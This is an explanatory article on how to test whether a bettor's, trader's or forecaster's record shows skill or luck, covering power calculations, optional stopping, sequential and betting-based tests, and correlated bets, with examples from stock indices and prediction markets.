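A test that randomises direction keeps the 20 outcomes fixed and, for each bet, picks the original contract or its opposite, which costs 5 cents, with equal probability. Only one of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations wins every bet, so the p-value is just under one in a million. Using profit instead of wins gives the same p-value, because every reversed bet loses the 5 cents it cost.

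A test that draws outcomes from the prices keeps the same bets and gives each a 95% chance of winning. All 20 bets win in about 36% of the random runs, so the p-value is 0.36.

Both calculations are correct, but they test different null hypotheses. The first assumes that the bettor chose sides by coin flip. The record is overwhelming evidence against this, and the bettor in fact always bought the favourite, which takes no information beyond the public price. The second assumes that the prices were right, and the record gives no reason to doubt it.

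This kind of false alarm is common. If many uninformed bettors each bought 20 such contracts, 36% would pass the direction test at the 5% level with profit as the statistic. Nearly all would pass with the number of wins as the statistic, because 15 wins are enough to pass.

At a price of 50 cents the two tests agree, since both give every bet an even chance of winning. The further prices are from 50 cents, the less being on the right side shows about skill. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* similarly distinguishes choosing the right side from getting a good price. A trader who buys the winning side makes 15 cents if the price was 85 cents and 50 cents if it was 50.

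Drawing outcomes from prices carries over any general error in the prices, such as the favourite–longshot bias. The simulation also has to reproduce any links between contracts, for example when two depend on the same election. Randomising direction avoids this difficulty because it keeps the actual outcomes.

A compromise is to simulate the baseline of similar bets described earlier. The simulation replaces each of the bettor's contracts with a randomly chosen one of similar price, timing and kind, and uses that contract's actual result. The null hypothesis is then that the bettor chose no better than chance among such contracts.

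### Technical rules against a coin toss

Biondo, Pluchino and colleagues (2013), in *Are random trading strategies more successful than technical ones?*, compared random trading with four rules that predict prices from past prices. They used share indices from Britain, Italy, Germany and the United States, each covering between 3,684 and 5,750 trading days. Each day, every strategy predicted whether the index would rise or fall the next day, and won if it was right.

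The random strategy predicted a rise or fall by coin toss. The momentum rule predicted a rise if the index was higher than seven days earlier, and a contrarian rule predicted the opposite of the latest movement. The other two used common trading indicators: the relative strength index, which compares recent gains with recent losses, and the MACD, which compares short-term and long-term averages.

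Biondo and colleagues divided each index's history into 3, 9, 18 or 30 equal periods and averaged each strategy's win rate across them. All five strategies won about 50% of the time on every index. Momentum usually had the highest win rate in Britain, the contrarian rule in Italy and the United States, and the relative strength index in Germany. Biondo and colleagues attribute these small differences to coincidence.

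The averages are good evidence that none of the rules had a large edge in predicting direction, but small edges are harder to rule out. Over 5,750 days, a coin-tosser's win rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so a rule with a true win rate of 51% could easily look like chance. Dividing the history into more periods does not help, because the average over equal periods is the win rate for the whole history.

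An average also can't show whether a rule worked only for a time. A rule that won 55% of the time in half of the periods and 45% in the other half would average 50%. Biondo and colleagues did find large differences within single periods, but chance alone produces such differences. With 30 periods, each has about 190 days on the American index, and a single coin-tosser's win rate would usually fall between 43% and 57%. Finding out whether a rule had good and bad times would require checking whether its win rates varied more than this.

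Biondo and colleagues also report that the random strategy's win rate fluctuated less from period to period than those of the technical rules, and conclude that random trading is less risky. At least part of this difference arises because they averaged each period's win rates over ten runs. Averaging has no effect on the technical rules, which make the same predictions in every run, but the random strategy makes new ones each time, so its average fluctuates only about a third as much as a single run (1/√10). In periods of 190 days, this reduces the standard deviation from 3.6 percentage points to 1.1. An investor who traded by tossing a coin would have only one run, and so would face the full 3.6 points.

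Win rates don't measure financial risk, because they don't account for how far the index moved. A rule that is right on half of all days can make money if it is right on the days with the largest moves, and can be ruinous if it is wrong on them. *Micro and Macro Benefits of Random Investments in Financial Markets* (Biondo, Pluchino and Rapisarda, 2014) repeated the comparison for the Italian and American indices with two of the technical rules, again counting wins and averaging over ten runs, and found similar results.

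Ten runs would also be too few for the test described above, because even a rule that beat all ten would have a p-value of 1/11, or 9%. Coin tosses don't match how often each rule predicted a rise. A matched test would shuffle each rule's own predictions several thousand times and compare profits as well as wins.

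## How many bets are needed, and can the test be stopped early?

A short record often fails to reveal a real edge, as the ten-toss examples showed. For edges of realistic size, a reliable test needs hundreds or thousands of bets.

### Calculating the number of bets

Let p0 be the baseline win rate and p1 the player's true win rate, and suppose that the player makes n independent bets of equal size. In a long record, the number of wins approximately follows a normal distribution. To pass a player without information only 5% of the time, the pass mark k has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above that player's average:

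k = n × p0 + z_a × √(n × p0 × (1 − p0)), with z_a = 1.645.

The skilled player averages n × p1 wins. To pass this player 80% of the time, which is a common target for power, the same mark has to lie 0.842 standard deviations below the skilled player's average:

k = n × p1 − z_b × √(n × p1 × (1 − p1)), with z_b = 0.842.

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n = [(z_a × √(p0 × (1 − p0)) + z_b × √(p1 × (1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0)]².

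For a true win rate of 55% against a baseline of 50%, the numerator is 0.822 + 0.419 = 1.241. Dividing by 0.05 gives 24.82, and squaring and rounding up gives 617 bets. The exact binomial calculation for 617 bets gives a pass mark of 330 wins and power of about 79%, so the approximation is good.

| True win rate | Edge over 50% | Bets needed | Time at ten bets a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | 153 | 4 months |
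| 55% | 5 points | 617 | 14 months |
| 52% | 2 points | about 3,860 | 7 years |
| 51% | 1 point | about 15,500 | 30 years |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of bets needed. Over n bets, the extra wins from an edge grow in proportion to n, while the spread due to luck grows with √n. With half the edge and four times as many bets, a player gets twice as many extra wins, but the spread also doubles, so the evidence is as strong as before. Near a 50% baseline, the formula for the number of bets needed reduces to about 1.55 divided by the square of the edge.

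A bettor who wins 55% of point-spread bets beats the 52.38% break-even rate by only 2.6 percentage points, so showing that the bettor is profitable takes about 2,240 bets, compared with 617 against a 50% baseline. Higher power or a stricter significance level also requires more bets. Against the 50% baseline, the same bettor needs 853 bets for 90% power, or about 1,000 for 80% power at a 1% significance level.

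The number of bets needed also depends on the odds. Suppose three prediction-market traders each have an expected return of 4% per trade before fees. One buys contracts at 90 cents, one at 50 cents and one at 10 cents, so their true win rates are 93.6%, 52% and 10.4%. By the same formula, they need about 380, 3,860 and 35,000 trades. Returns on long shots vary so much from trade to trade that a 4% advantage is very hard to detect.

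### What a short record can show

With 100 bets at even odds, the pass mark at the 5% level is 59 wins. A bettor with a true win rate of 55% passes only about 24% of the time.

Bettors who pass also look better than they are. Their win rate is at least 59%, an apparent edge of nine points or more, when their real edge is five. Bettors picked for significant results over short records will therefore probably do worse afterwards, even if they are all skilled.

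### From bets to years

For an investment record, the usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, and the usual test divides the average excess return by its standard error. The result is called the t-statistic. A value of 2 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of a little over 2% in a long record. If returns in different years are independent, the standard error of the average after T years is the annual standard deviation divided by √T, so

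t = annual Sharpe ratio × √T.

Price Action Lab's *Track Record Length For Determining Fund Manager Skill* gives an example from the finance professor Kenneth French. If a manager beats the market by an average of 5% a year with a volatility (annual standard deviation) of 20%, the ratio of the two is 0.25, and t takes 64 years to reach 2. A manager who beats the market by 10% a year with the same volatility needs 16 years.

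After 64 years, this manager still has only a 50% chance of reaching t = 2, because t varies around its average. For 80% power at the 5% level, t has to average about 2.49 (the sum of 1.645 and 0.842), which takes 99 years.

| Annual Sharpe ratio | Years until t averages 2 | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 25 |
| 1 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

French's figure assumes that the excess return has a volatility of 20%. Most funds rise and fall with the market, so the difference between the fund and the market fluctuates less than the fund itself. If that difference has a volatility of 10%, a manager with a 5% advantage needs 16 years instead of 64.

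Measuring returns more often does not shorten the time needed to detect skill. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2019) gives the t-statistic as √n times the Sharpe ratio per period, where n is the number of periods. Switching from annual to daily returns multiplies n by about 252, the number of trading days in a year, but divides the ratio per period by √252, so the t-statistic stays the same. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) puts the standard deviation of the noise in a daily Sharpe ratio at roughly 0.06 for a one-year backtest (a test on past data) and 0.02 for a ten-year one, or about 1.0 and 0.3 in annual terms.

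Making more independent bets does help. A bettor who wins 55% of even-money bets gains 10% of the stake on average, with a standard deviation of 99.5%, so the Sharpe ratio is about 0.1 per bet. After 617 bets, t averages 2.5, which matches the table of win rates. If the bettor makes all those bets in one year, the annual Sharpe ratio is also 2.5. A fund that makes a few large decisions a year cannot accumulate evidence that fast.

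Price Action Lab objects that over such long periods the skill may disappear, for example when too many traders adopt the same strategy. Noguer i Alonso (2026) likewise points out in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* that a signal may fade before anyone can estimate it precisely enough to profit from it. A significant result after several decades is evidence of an average edge over that period, but the edge may no longer exist. Investors who wait for such a result also miss good managers.

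Many published Sharpe ratios come without any of these calculations. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists five major errors, including ignoring the required sample size and ignoring statistical power. It recommends calculating a minimum track record length, which is the amount of data needed before anyone should trust the result. Another of the five errors is the misreading of p-values described earlier. Benhamou and colleagues come close to making this error when they define a manager's "skill percentage" as one minus the p-value.

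### A 26-day pilot on Kalshi

A high Sharpe ratio over a short period can look like much stronger evidence of skill than it is. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 3 model $200 to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market, for 26 days in April and May 2026. The agent sized its bets using a rule that the paper derives for turning accurate forecasts into profit. It filled 236 orders in 129 markets and ended with $360.67, a return of 80%, with a reported Sharpe ratio of 3.35.

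That ratio is an annual figure, which Gu and colleagues obtained by multiplying the daily ratio by √365. The period was only 26/365 of a year, so

t = 3.35 × √(26/365) = 0.89.

The p-value is about 19%. If the agent kept up the same ratio, t would reach 2 after about 130 days.

Gu and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio of 0.90 to 6.12, which would rule out zero. If daily returns are independent and roughly normal, the standard formula gives a far wider interval, about −2.9 to 9.6, and it would take nearly five months of trading to get one as narrow as they report. The formula is only a guide, because daily returns from a small prediction-market account are probably not normal, but 26 observations are too few to establish how far from normal the returns are.

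A handful of trades also produced much of the profit. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. A single contract, on whether the US president would sign any executive orders in a particular week, made $19, or about 12% of the total gain. The number of markets supports a similar conclusion to the Sharpe ratio, because even 129 independent bets at even odds would have an 80% chance of detecting an edge only if it were at least about 11 percentage points.

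Gu and colleagues state that they wanted to find out whether their method could survive real fees, gaps between buying and selling prices, and partly filled orders. They did not aim to establish a reliable trading advantage. The pilot shows that the agent could trade under those conditions but does not establish whether the agent had an edge.

### Stopping when the record looks good

Checking the p-value along the way and stopping as soon as it falls below 5% makes false positives much more common. Stopping early is tempting because the test requires so many bets.

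Suppose a bettor without information plans 1,000 bets and tests the record after every 100. Each test has about a 5% chance of a false positive. If the record looks good after 300 bets, the bettor stops and announces the result, although further bets would probably have brought the win rate back towards the baseline. A lucky record at any one of the ten checks is therefore enough to produce a false positive.

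With ten separate records, the chance of at least one false positive would be 40%. It is lower here because each check includes all the bets from the earlier ones. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the rates for medical trials, where researchers face the same problem. The figures are for equally spaced checks and two-sided tests, which count unusually bad results as well as unusually good ones. The last column shows how strict each check must be to keep the overall rate at 5%.

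| Number of checks | False positives when each check uses 5% | Level needed at each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | |
| 1,000 | 53% | |
| Unlimited | 100% | |

A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gave nearly the same result, with 37.6% false positives after 100 checks. In simulations for *Data monitoring committees for clinical trials evaluating treatments of COVID-19* (2020), repeated one-sided tests at the 5% level also raised the false-positive rate, to about 20%.

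The rate reaches 100% because new bets always come to outnumber the old ones. Each time the number of bets quadruples, three-quarters of them are new, so the player gets a largely fresh chance of a lucky result. A player who never has to stop gets endless such chances, at 100 bets, 400, 1,600 and so on, and eventually one succeeds.

Combining the p-value with the sample-size formula does not solve the problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) tested a rule of stopping only when the p-value is below 5% and the sample has reached the size the formula requires for the effect observed so far. After 10,000 observations, the false-positive rate was still more than twice the intended 5%, because a lucky record makes the edge look large and the formula requires few observations for a large edge.

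### Planning the checks in advance

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of checks beforehand and use a stricter significance level for each. With ten checks, each two-sided p-value has to be below 1.06%. At the last check, after 1,000 even bets, the bettor therefore needs 541 wins instead of 532.

Pocock illustrates this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, treating it as if the researchers had planned five checks. At the fifth check, the difference in response rates was significant at the 5% level but not at the required 1.58% level. Pocock called the apparent advantage "interesting but inconclusive".

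This method suits a fund that reviews its managers every quarter for a set number of years. It is little use for a record that someone else chose to publish, because an outsider rarely knows how often the player checked the results or how long they would have been willing to continue.

### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows the results to be checked after every observation. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* notes that manufacturers used it for quality control. The test compares two specific hypotheses, for example that a bettor wins 50% of the time or 55% of the time.

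The test keeps track of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first. It starts at 1. Each win multiplies it by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each loss multiplies it by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. For a false-positive rate of about 5% and a power of about 80%, the rules are:

- Stop and conclude that the bettor has the edge if the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16.
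- Stop and conclude that the bettor does not have it if the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21.
- Otherwise, wait for the next bet.

Wald's approximations give an average length of about 380 bets if the true win rate is 55% and about 270 if it is 50%, compared with 617 for the fixed test. The average is shorter because the ratio reaches a limit early in clear cases, though some records take longer than 617 bets.

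The test has never become common in medical trials. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be because the test can go on forever if the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. But with independent bets, it always ends eventually. In this example, the average length peaks at about 430 bets, when the true win rate is close to 52.5%. The more serious problem for judging bettors is that the test must end in one of two verdicts, and a bettor with a true win rate of 52% will usually be judged to have "no edge".

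### Testing by betting

A newer approach requires no minimum number of bets and lets the tester stop at any time for any reason. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), the statistician Glenn Shafer proposes testing a hypothesis by betting against it. If the bets multiply the money at risk many times, the hypothesis is probably wrong.

To test a player's record, the tester starts with an imaginary dollar. Before each of the player's bets, the tester stakes part of this money on the player being right, at odds that would be fair if the player had no information. At a 50% baseline these are even odds, so if the tester stakes 10% of the money each time, a win multiplies it by 1.1 and a loss by 0.9.

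These are the same factors as in Wald's test, because the imaginary money is a likelihood ratio. In general, a win multiplies it by p1/p0 and a loss by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), where p1 is the win rate the tester has in mind. Bets at different prices are easy to combine this way. For a contract at 80 cents that the tester thinks has an 84% chance of paying out, the factors are 1.05 for a win and 0.8 for a loss.

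If the player has no information, every imaginary bet is fair, and the tester's money stays at $1 on average. It can still grow by luck, but by Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. For α = 5%, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, no matter how long the record runs or how often anyone checks it.

Suppose a tester who starts with $1 had a 6% chance of reaching $20 in a fair game. If the tester always stopped on reaching $20, the average final amount would be at least 0.06 × $20 = $1.20, since the money can never fall below zero. But no stopping rule can raise the average above $1 in a fair game, so the chance must be below 6%. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews the many tests that statisticians have since built on this principle.

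With stakes of 10%, the records discussed earlier give the following results:

| Record at even odds | Ordinary p-value | What $1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 wins in 10 | 5.5% | $1.74 |
| 540 wins in 1,000 | 0.6% | $20.12 |
| 600 wins in 1,000 | 1.4 in 10 billion | $3.4 million |

The middle row shows that a test that can be stopped at any time requires a stronger record, since one that would easily pass a test with a fixed number of bets only just reaches $20. Eight wins in ten would not have reached $20 with any constant stake. Even the best one, 60%, would have reached only $6.87, and no one could have known it in advance.

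### How long the imaginary money takes to grow

Money that grows by multiplication is easiest to follow through its logarithm. If the player's true win rate is 55% and the tester stakes 10%, the logarithm grows on average by

0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) = 0.0050

per bet. Reaching $20 requires a total growth of ln(20) = 3.0, so it takes some 600 bets on average, about as many as the fixed test needs for 80% power. The time varies widely. By an approximate calculation, half of all 55% bettors get there within about 460 bets, but it takes about 870 before 80% of them have done so.

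For a small edge, the growth per bet is about twice the square of the edge, so halving the edge quadruples the number of bets needed. A bettor with a true win rate of 52% needs about 3,740 bets on average if the tester stakes the ideal 4%.

Stakes of 10% would be too high for this bettor, and the imaginary money would shrink in the long run. Choosing a 10% stake, like choosing the hypotheses in Wald's test, means guessing the size of the edge. Instead of relying on one guess, the tester can split the dollar among several accounts with different stakes and add up their balances. The total still isn't expected to grow if the bettor has no edge, so the 5% limit holds. But when there is an edge, the total grows more slowly because part of the dollar goes to guesses that are far off.

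### What the tester may change along the way

The tester does not need a complete plan. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) explains that the tester may change direction at any point, as long as they place each bet before seeing its result and risk only the money left from the previous bets. Someone who has followed a bettor for a season can then decide to follow another season, with a different stake or in a different sport. If the first season turned $1 into $4 and the second turns each dollar into $6, the tester ends with $24.

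A bad season counts in the same way. If the second season turns $1 into 30 cents, the total falls from $4 to $1.20, and the tester can't start again with a new dollar. Choosing the stakes or the starting point after seeing the results would also break the rule, so for a completed record the tester has to set the stakes without using the outcomes and begin with the first bet.

If a tester's $1 stake grows to $25 and then falls to $8, both amounts are useful. Shafer's *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) describes a principle for using one divided by the highest amount reached so far as a p-value, here 4%. The later losses don't invalidate this p-value, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest amount reached at any time. The current $8 is what the tester can carry into further bets. It reflects the recent losses, so it better indicates whether the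 player still seems to have an edge.

The $20 threshold is stricter than necessary if the test has a final date. Testers in a fair game average $1, but some of that average comes from those who jump past $20 or finish below it with money left, so the chance of reaching $20 is below 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate a lower threshold when the maximum number of bets is fixed in advance. The tester can still stop early, but continuing past the maximum may push the false-positive rate above 5%.

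## What if the bets are not independent?

The binomial test counts every bet as separate evidence. Real bets often win or lose together, so a long winning record may depend on only a few events.

### Two bets on one coin

Berdondini (2019), in *The professional trader's paradox*, imagines two people separated by a screen. One tosses a coin as often as they like during a fixed period. The other cannot see the coin but can bet at any moment on which side is up. The tosser tosses once, at the start, and gets heads. The bettor bets on heads twice and wins both times.

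The player and the tosser disagree about how likely this result was by chance. The player had a 50% chance in each bet and calculates 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The tosser says 50% because there was only one toss.

Conditional probability settles the question. If E1 means winning the first bet and E2 means winning the second, then

P(E1 and E2) = P(E1) × P(E2 | E1),

where P(E2 | E1) is the probability of winning the second bet given that the first one won. The player takes this to be 50%. But the coin has not moved between the bets, so anyone who wins with heads the first time is certain to win with heads again. The answer is 0.5 × 1 = 50%, and the tosser is right.

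If the coin had been tossed again between the bets, 25% would have been correct. The player cannot know which calculation applies without knowing how many times the coin was tossed. Berdondini argues that traders make the same mistake as the player when they treat all their trades as independent.

Berdondini later extends the idea to a system that switches between two states. Someone who correctly forecasts the new state just after a switch, and forecasts it again before the next switch, gets credit for only one forecast. This is too strict for a real market, where a trend can end at any time and the second forecast could have been wrong. Suppose the tosser had a 50% chance of tossing again between the two bets. Then P(E2 | E1) is 75%, and the chance of winning both bets is 37.5%, so the second win counts as partial evidence, but less than a win on an independent bet would.

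### The effective number of bets

The correlation r measures how closely the results of two bets are linked. It is 0 if the bets are independent and 1 if they always win or lose together. In the example with a possible second toss, it is 0.5.

Suppose a record has n bets in equal groups of m, with correlation r between any two bets in the same group and none between groups. Each bet adds p × (1 − p) to the variance of the group's wins, as before. Each bet is also linked to m − 1 others, and each link adds r × p × (1 − p). The variance is therefore 1 + (m − 1) × r times what it would be for independent bets, and the effective number of bets is

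n / [1 + (m − 1) × r].

Statisticians call the divisor the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where people from the same place tend to give similar answers.

For 200 bets in 20 groups of 10 with r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the record carries about as much information as 36 independent bets. The table shows how correlation changes the evidence from 120 wins in 200 bets against a 50% baseline. The last column gives the number of bets needed to detect a true win rate of 55% with 80% power, calculated by multiplying the 617 from the sample-size formula by the design effect. *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) describes the same adjustment for medical trials.

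| Correlation within groups | Effective number of bets | p-value for 120 wins | Bets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.3% | 617 |
| 0.1 | 105 | about 2% | about 1,170 |
| 0.5 | 36 | about 12% | about 3,390 |
| 1 | 20 | 25% | 6,170 |

Even a weak link matters when the groups are large. A correlation of 0.1 nearly halves the effective number of bets.

*Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020), which deals with many neurons recorded from each animal, defines the correlation as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. The same calculation can estimate the correlation in a bettor's record, but only roughly if there are just 20 groups.

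For groups of unequal size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* suggests using the average size as m. This works if the sizes are similar, but betting records often have one event with far more bets than the rest. Suppose a bettor places 100 bets on one election and one bet on each of 100 other events, with r = 0.5 within the election. The average group size is about 2, which gives an effective number of 134. The correct number is about 8, because the election bets account for most of the variance. It comes from replacing m with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n, which here is (100² + 100 × 1²) / 200 = 50.5.

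The effective number also depends on the statistic. In an experiment with 1,000 linked observations, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found them equivalent to about 217 independent observations for measuring how often values exceeded the median, and 621 for how often they exceeded the 95th percentile. A betting record may likewise have different effective numbers for its win rate and its rate of very large wins.

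### Why more bets on the same events hardly help

Adding more bets to existing groups soon provides little extra evidence. If the bettor with 20 groups made 100 bets in each instead of 10, the total would rise from 200 to 2,000, but the effective number would rise only from 36 to just under 40. The effective number can never exceed the number of groups divided by r, which is 40 here.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, apply this to election forecasters. A forecaster predicts the result in every state, but these results are not independent because an error in the polls tends to affect many states at once. If the correlation between states were 0.2, the 51 results (including the District of Columbia) would count as fewer than five independent ones, and predicting every county as well could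 not raise that number above five.

Grimmer and colleagues calculate that, counting only national winners, a forecaster who is right 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of a pundit who guesses by coin toss. Berry (2024) disagrees in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, arguing that various statistical methods allow a timely verdict and that forecasts that have survived many elections are probably informative. State results can speed up the evaluation, but the gain depends on how correlated they are, which is hard to estimate from a few elections.

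### Who made money on the 2024 election?

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied trading on Kalshi's election markets from October 4, 2024 to election day. They found that 33.7% of traders in zip codes that voted less than 40% Republican made a profit, compared with 50.6% of traders in zip codes that voted more than 60% Republican. Traders in Republican areas may have been better forecasters, or they may just have bought more contracts on Donald Trump, who won.

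To separate the two explanations, Crane and Strumpf compared each zip code's votes in 2020 and 2024. They reasoned that if Republican areas had better forecasters, traders in long-standing Republican areas, as measured by the 2020 vote, should have earned more. Among zip codes with the same 2024 vote, however, traders earned less where the 2020 vote had been more Republican. Profit was higher where the vote had shifted towards Trump, and Crane and Strumpf conclude that this is where the buyers of Trump contracts lived.

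They also adjusted for which side each trader had backed. Before this adjustment, their model predicted that a trader in an entirely Republican zip code would earn 53 cents more per dollar traded than one in an entirely Democratic zip code. Once they included the share of each trader's money that went on Republican positions, the difference fell to 2 cents. Older traders had also made a profit more often than younger ones, but that difference also disappeared after the adjustment.

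This is good evidence that location and age mattered only through which side traders took. It does not show that taking the right side was luck, since a good forecaster would also have bought Trump contracts. The comparison of the two votes does not show this either, because traders who noticed their neighbours changing their minds would have produced the same pattern. Crane and Strumpf consider this possibility when they analyse which side traders took, but find it less likely because the most active traders' positions did not follow local politics.

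Adding more traders could not show whether they were skilled or lucky, because their bets depended on the same election. Crane and Strumpf score different groups by subtracting the number of wins that the prices implied from the actual number of winning purchases, then dividing by the standard deviation for independent bets. People with more than 100 trades who bet mainly on one side won 59.6% of the time, compared with the 51.0% implied by the prices they paid. Their score was +25.8, which would rule out luck if the purchases were independent. Crane and Strumpf warn against that conclusion and say that one election cannot distinguish this result from luck.

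If Kamala Harris had won, the 59.6% of purchases that paid out would have lost and the other 40.4% would have won, for a score of about −32. The same trades would then have looked like overwhelming evidence of bad judgement. Kalshi's prices in the last month implied, on average, about a 57% chance that Trump would win, so neither outcome would have been very surprising.

The score is more useful for traders who bought both sides, because the election result largely cancels out and the score mostly reflects whether they paid good prices. The active traders among them won 50.7% of the time, compared with the 51.4% implied by their prices, so they paid roughly fair prices.

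### Common sources of dependence

Trades that look separate are not independent if their holding periods overlap. Someone who buys the same index fund every Monday and sells each purchase four weeks later makes 52 trades a year, but neighbouring trades share three of their four weeks. If weekly returns are independent, the 52 trades provide about as much evidence as 13 independent trades. The *Wall Street Journal*'s dartboard contests, discussed later, overlapped in a similar way.

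Prediction markets often list several contracts on one event. *Whether Is Not When* describes 25 Polymarket contracts on whether the United States would strike Iran by various dates, all trading a week before the strike of February 28, 2026. The strike settled 18 of them as "yes". A trader who had bought "yes" on all 18 would have had 18 wins from a single event.

Polymarket's event groupings are an imperfect guide to which bets are linked. According to Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, some events contain alternative answers to one question, while others contain related questions that can have more than one correct answer. Markets in different events can also depend on the same news.

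A shared market trend links trades in different assets. If each pair of 20 shares has a correlation of 0.3, buying all 20 counts as about three independent bets. Subtracting the market's return from each share's return removes much of this correlation, though shares in the same industry still tend to move together.

Ten accounts that copy one trader's bets provide no more evidence about the method than the original account does. Jia and Sun's simulated purchases, for example, were copied from successful accounts. One person can also use several accounts, as Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe point out. Crane and Strumpf mention a trader who used several Polymarket accounts to build a position on Trump reported at more than $30 million. Counting each account as a separate successful forecaster would count that trader's opinion several times.

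### Randomising whole events

A sign-randomisation test can allow for linked bets by reversing them together:

1. Group all the trades that depend on the same event.
2. Toss one coin per event. On heads, keep the direction of every trade in the group, and on tails, reverse them all.
3. Calculate the total profit, repeat many times and find the p-value as before.

In Berdondini's game, reversing each bet separately gives four combinations, only one of which wins both bets, so the p-value is 25%, the player's figure. Reversing both bets together gives two combinations and a p-value of 50%, the tosser's figure. The first method counts the second bet as extra evidence of skill, although repeating a bet takes no information. If a player places five equal bets on the same side of one toss and wins, this method gives a p-value of 1/32, or 3.1%. Half of uninformed players who bet this way would therefore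 pass at the 5% level.

The London Business School and Yale study of Polymarket randomised at the event level. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* explains that this handles both positions built over several trades and linked bets such as "Trump wins" and "Harris loses". The study tested only accounts that had traded in at least ten events.

The drawback is that a record with few events can hardly ever pass. Five events allow only 2^5 = 32 combinations, so a trader has to make a profit on all five to get a p-value below 5%. Someone with an 80% chance of profiting from each event would do this only a third of the time. With ten events, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,024.

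Choosing the groups also takes judgement. *Whether Is Not When* tested accounts that had traded in at least five "ladders", which are sets of contracts on the same question with different deadlines. It reversed all of an account's trades in a ladder together. But its 338 ladders belong to only 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the United States and Iran, and ladders in the same storyline may be linked. If they are, the p-values for some accounts are too low.

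### Resampling events and blocks of time

Resampling, also called bootstrapping, estimates how much a result might vary by building new records from pieces of the real one. For linked bets, the pieces should be whole events. If a record covers 40 events, the computer draws 40 at random, allowing repeats, and includes every bet on each event drawn. It then calculates the average profit above the baseline and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

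*Whether Is Not When* resampled whole storylines to measure how much information Polymarket prices gave about the dates of events. Prices reduced the error about dates by 9% compared with a forecast that spread the probability evenly over time, but the interval ran from −7% to 26%. It was that wide because the 12,573 daily readings of the ladders came from only 45 storylines. Resampling whole groups can still overstate the evidence when there are fewer than about 20 groups, because the intervals then tend to be too narrow.

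Daily trading returns often have no clear events to group by. A block bootstrap uses stretches of consecutive days instead:

1. Subtract the average return from every day's return, so that the series has no edge but keeps its ups and downs.
2. Choose a block length longer than the links between days are likely to last, for example 20 days for trades held for a week.
3. Draw blocks at random, allowing repeats, and join them until the new series is as long as the original.
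4. Calculate its average return and repeat several thousand times. The p-value comes from the number of averages at least as high as the real one.

If the record covers several assets, each block has to use the same dates for all of them to preserve the shared market trend. Short blocks break the links between results on nearby days and make the p-value too low. Longer blocks preserve those links, but there are fewer of them to draw from. A 1,000-day record contains 50 separate 20-day blocks but only ten 100-day blocks, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

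### Counting one result per event

The simplest remedy is to keep one bet per event, such as the first, and use the ordinary binomial test. The rule for choosing which bet to keep must not depend on the results. This method doesn't require an estimate of the correlation, but it discards information when the bets are only partly linked.

In the example with 20 groups and r = 0.5, keeping one bet per group leaves 20 bets instead of an effective 36. Passing the test then takes 15 wins, which a bettor with a true win rate of 60% gets about 13% of the time. A test that used all 200 bets and corrected for their correlation would detect the same edge about 33% of the time. Averaging the results within each group and testing the averages keeps most of this power.

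Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) took the averaging approach in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*. They collected about 93,000 AI predictions on 111 Polymarket markets about Ukraine, with partly overlapping forecast periods, and treated each market as one independent unit. For the 65 markets on territory, they had 80% power only for effects of at least 0.35 standard deviations. The observed differences in accuracy were 0.25 to 0.31 standard deviations, too small to detect reliably.

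One of their main results does not seem to follow this rule. When English-language news moved a prediction towards Russia capturing territory, the move was wrong 64% to 72% of the time, with a reported p-value below one in a million. Even at 72%, 65 independent markets would give a p-value of about 3 in 10,000, so the test must have counted individual predictions. The pattern may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

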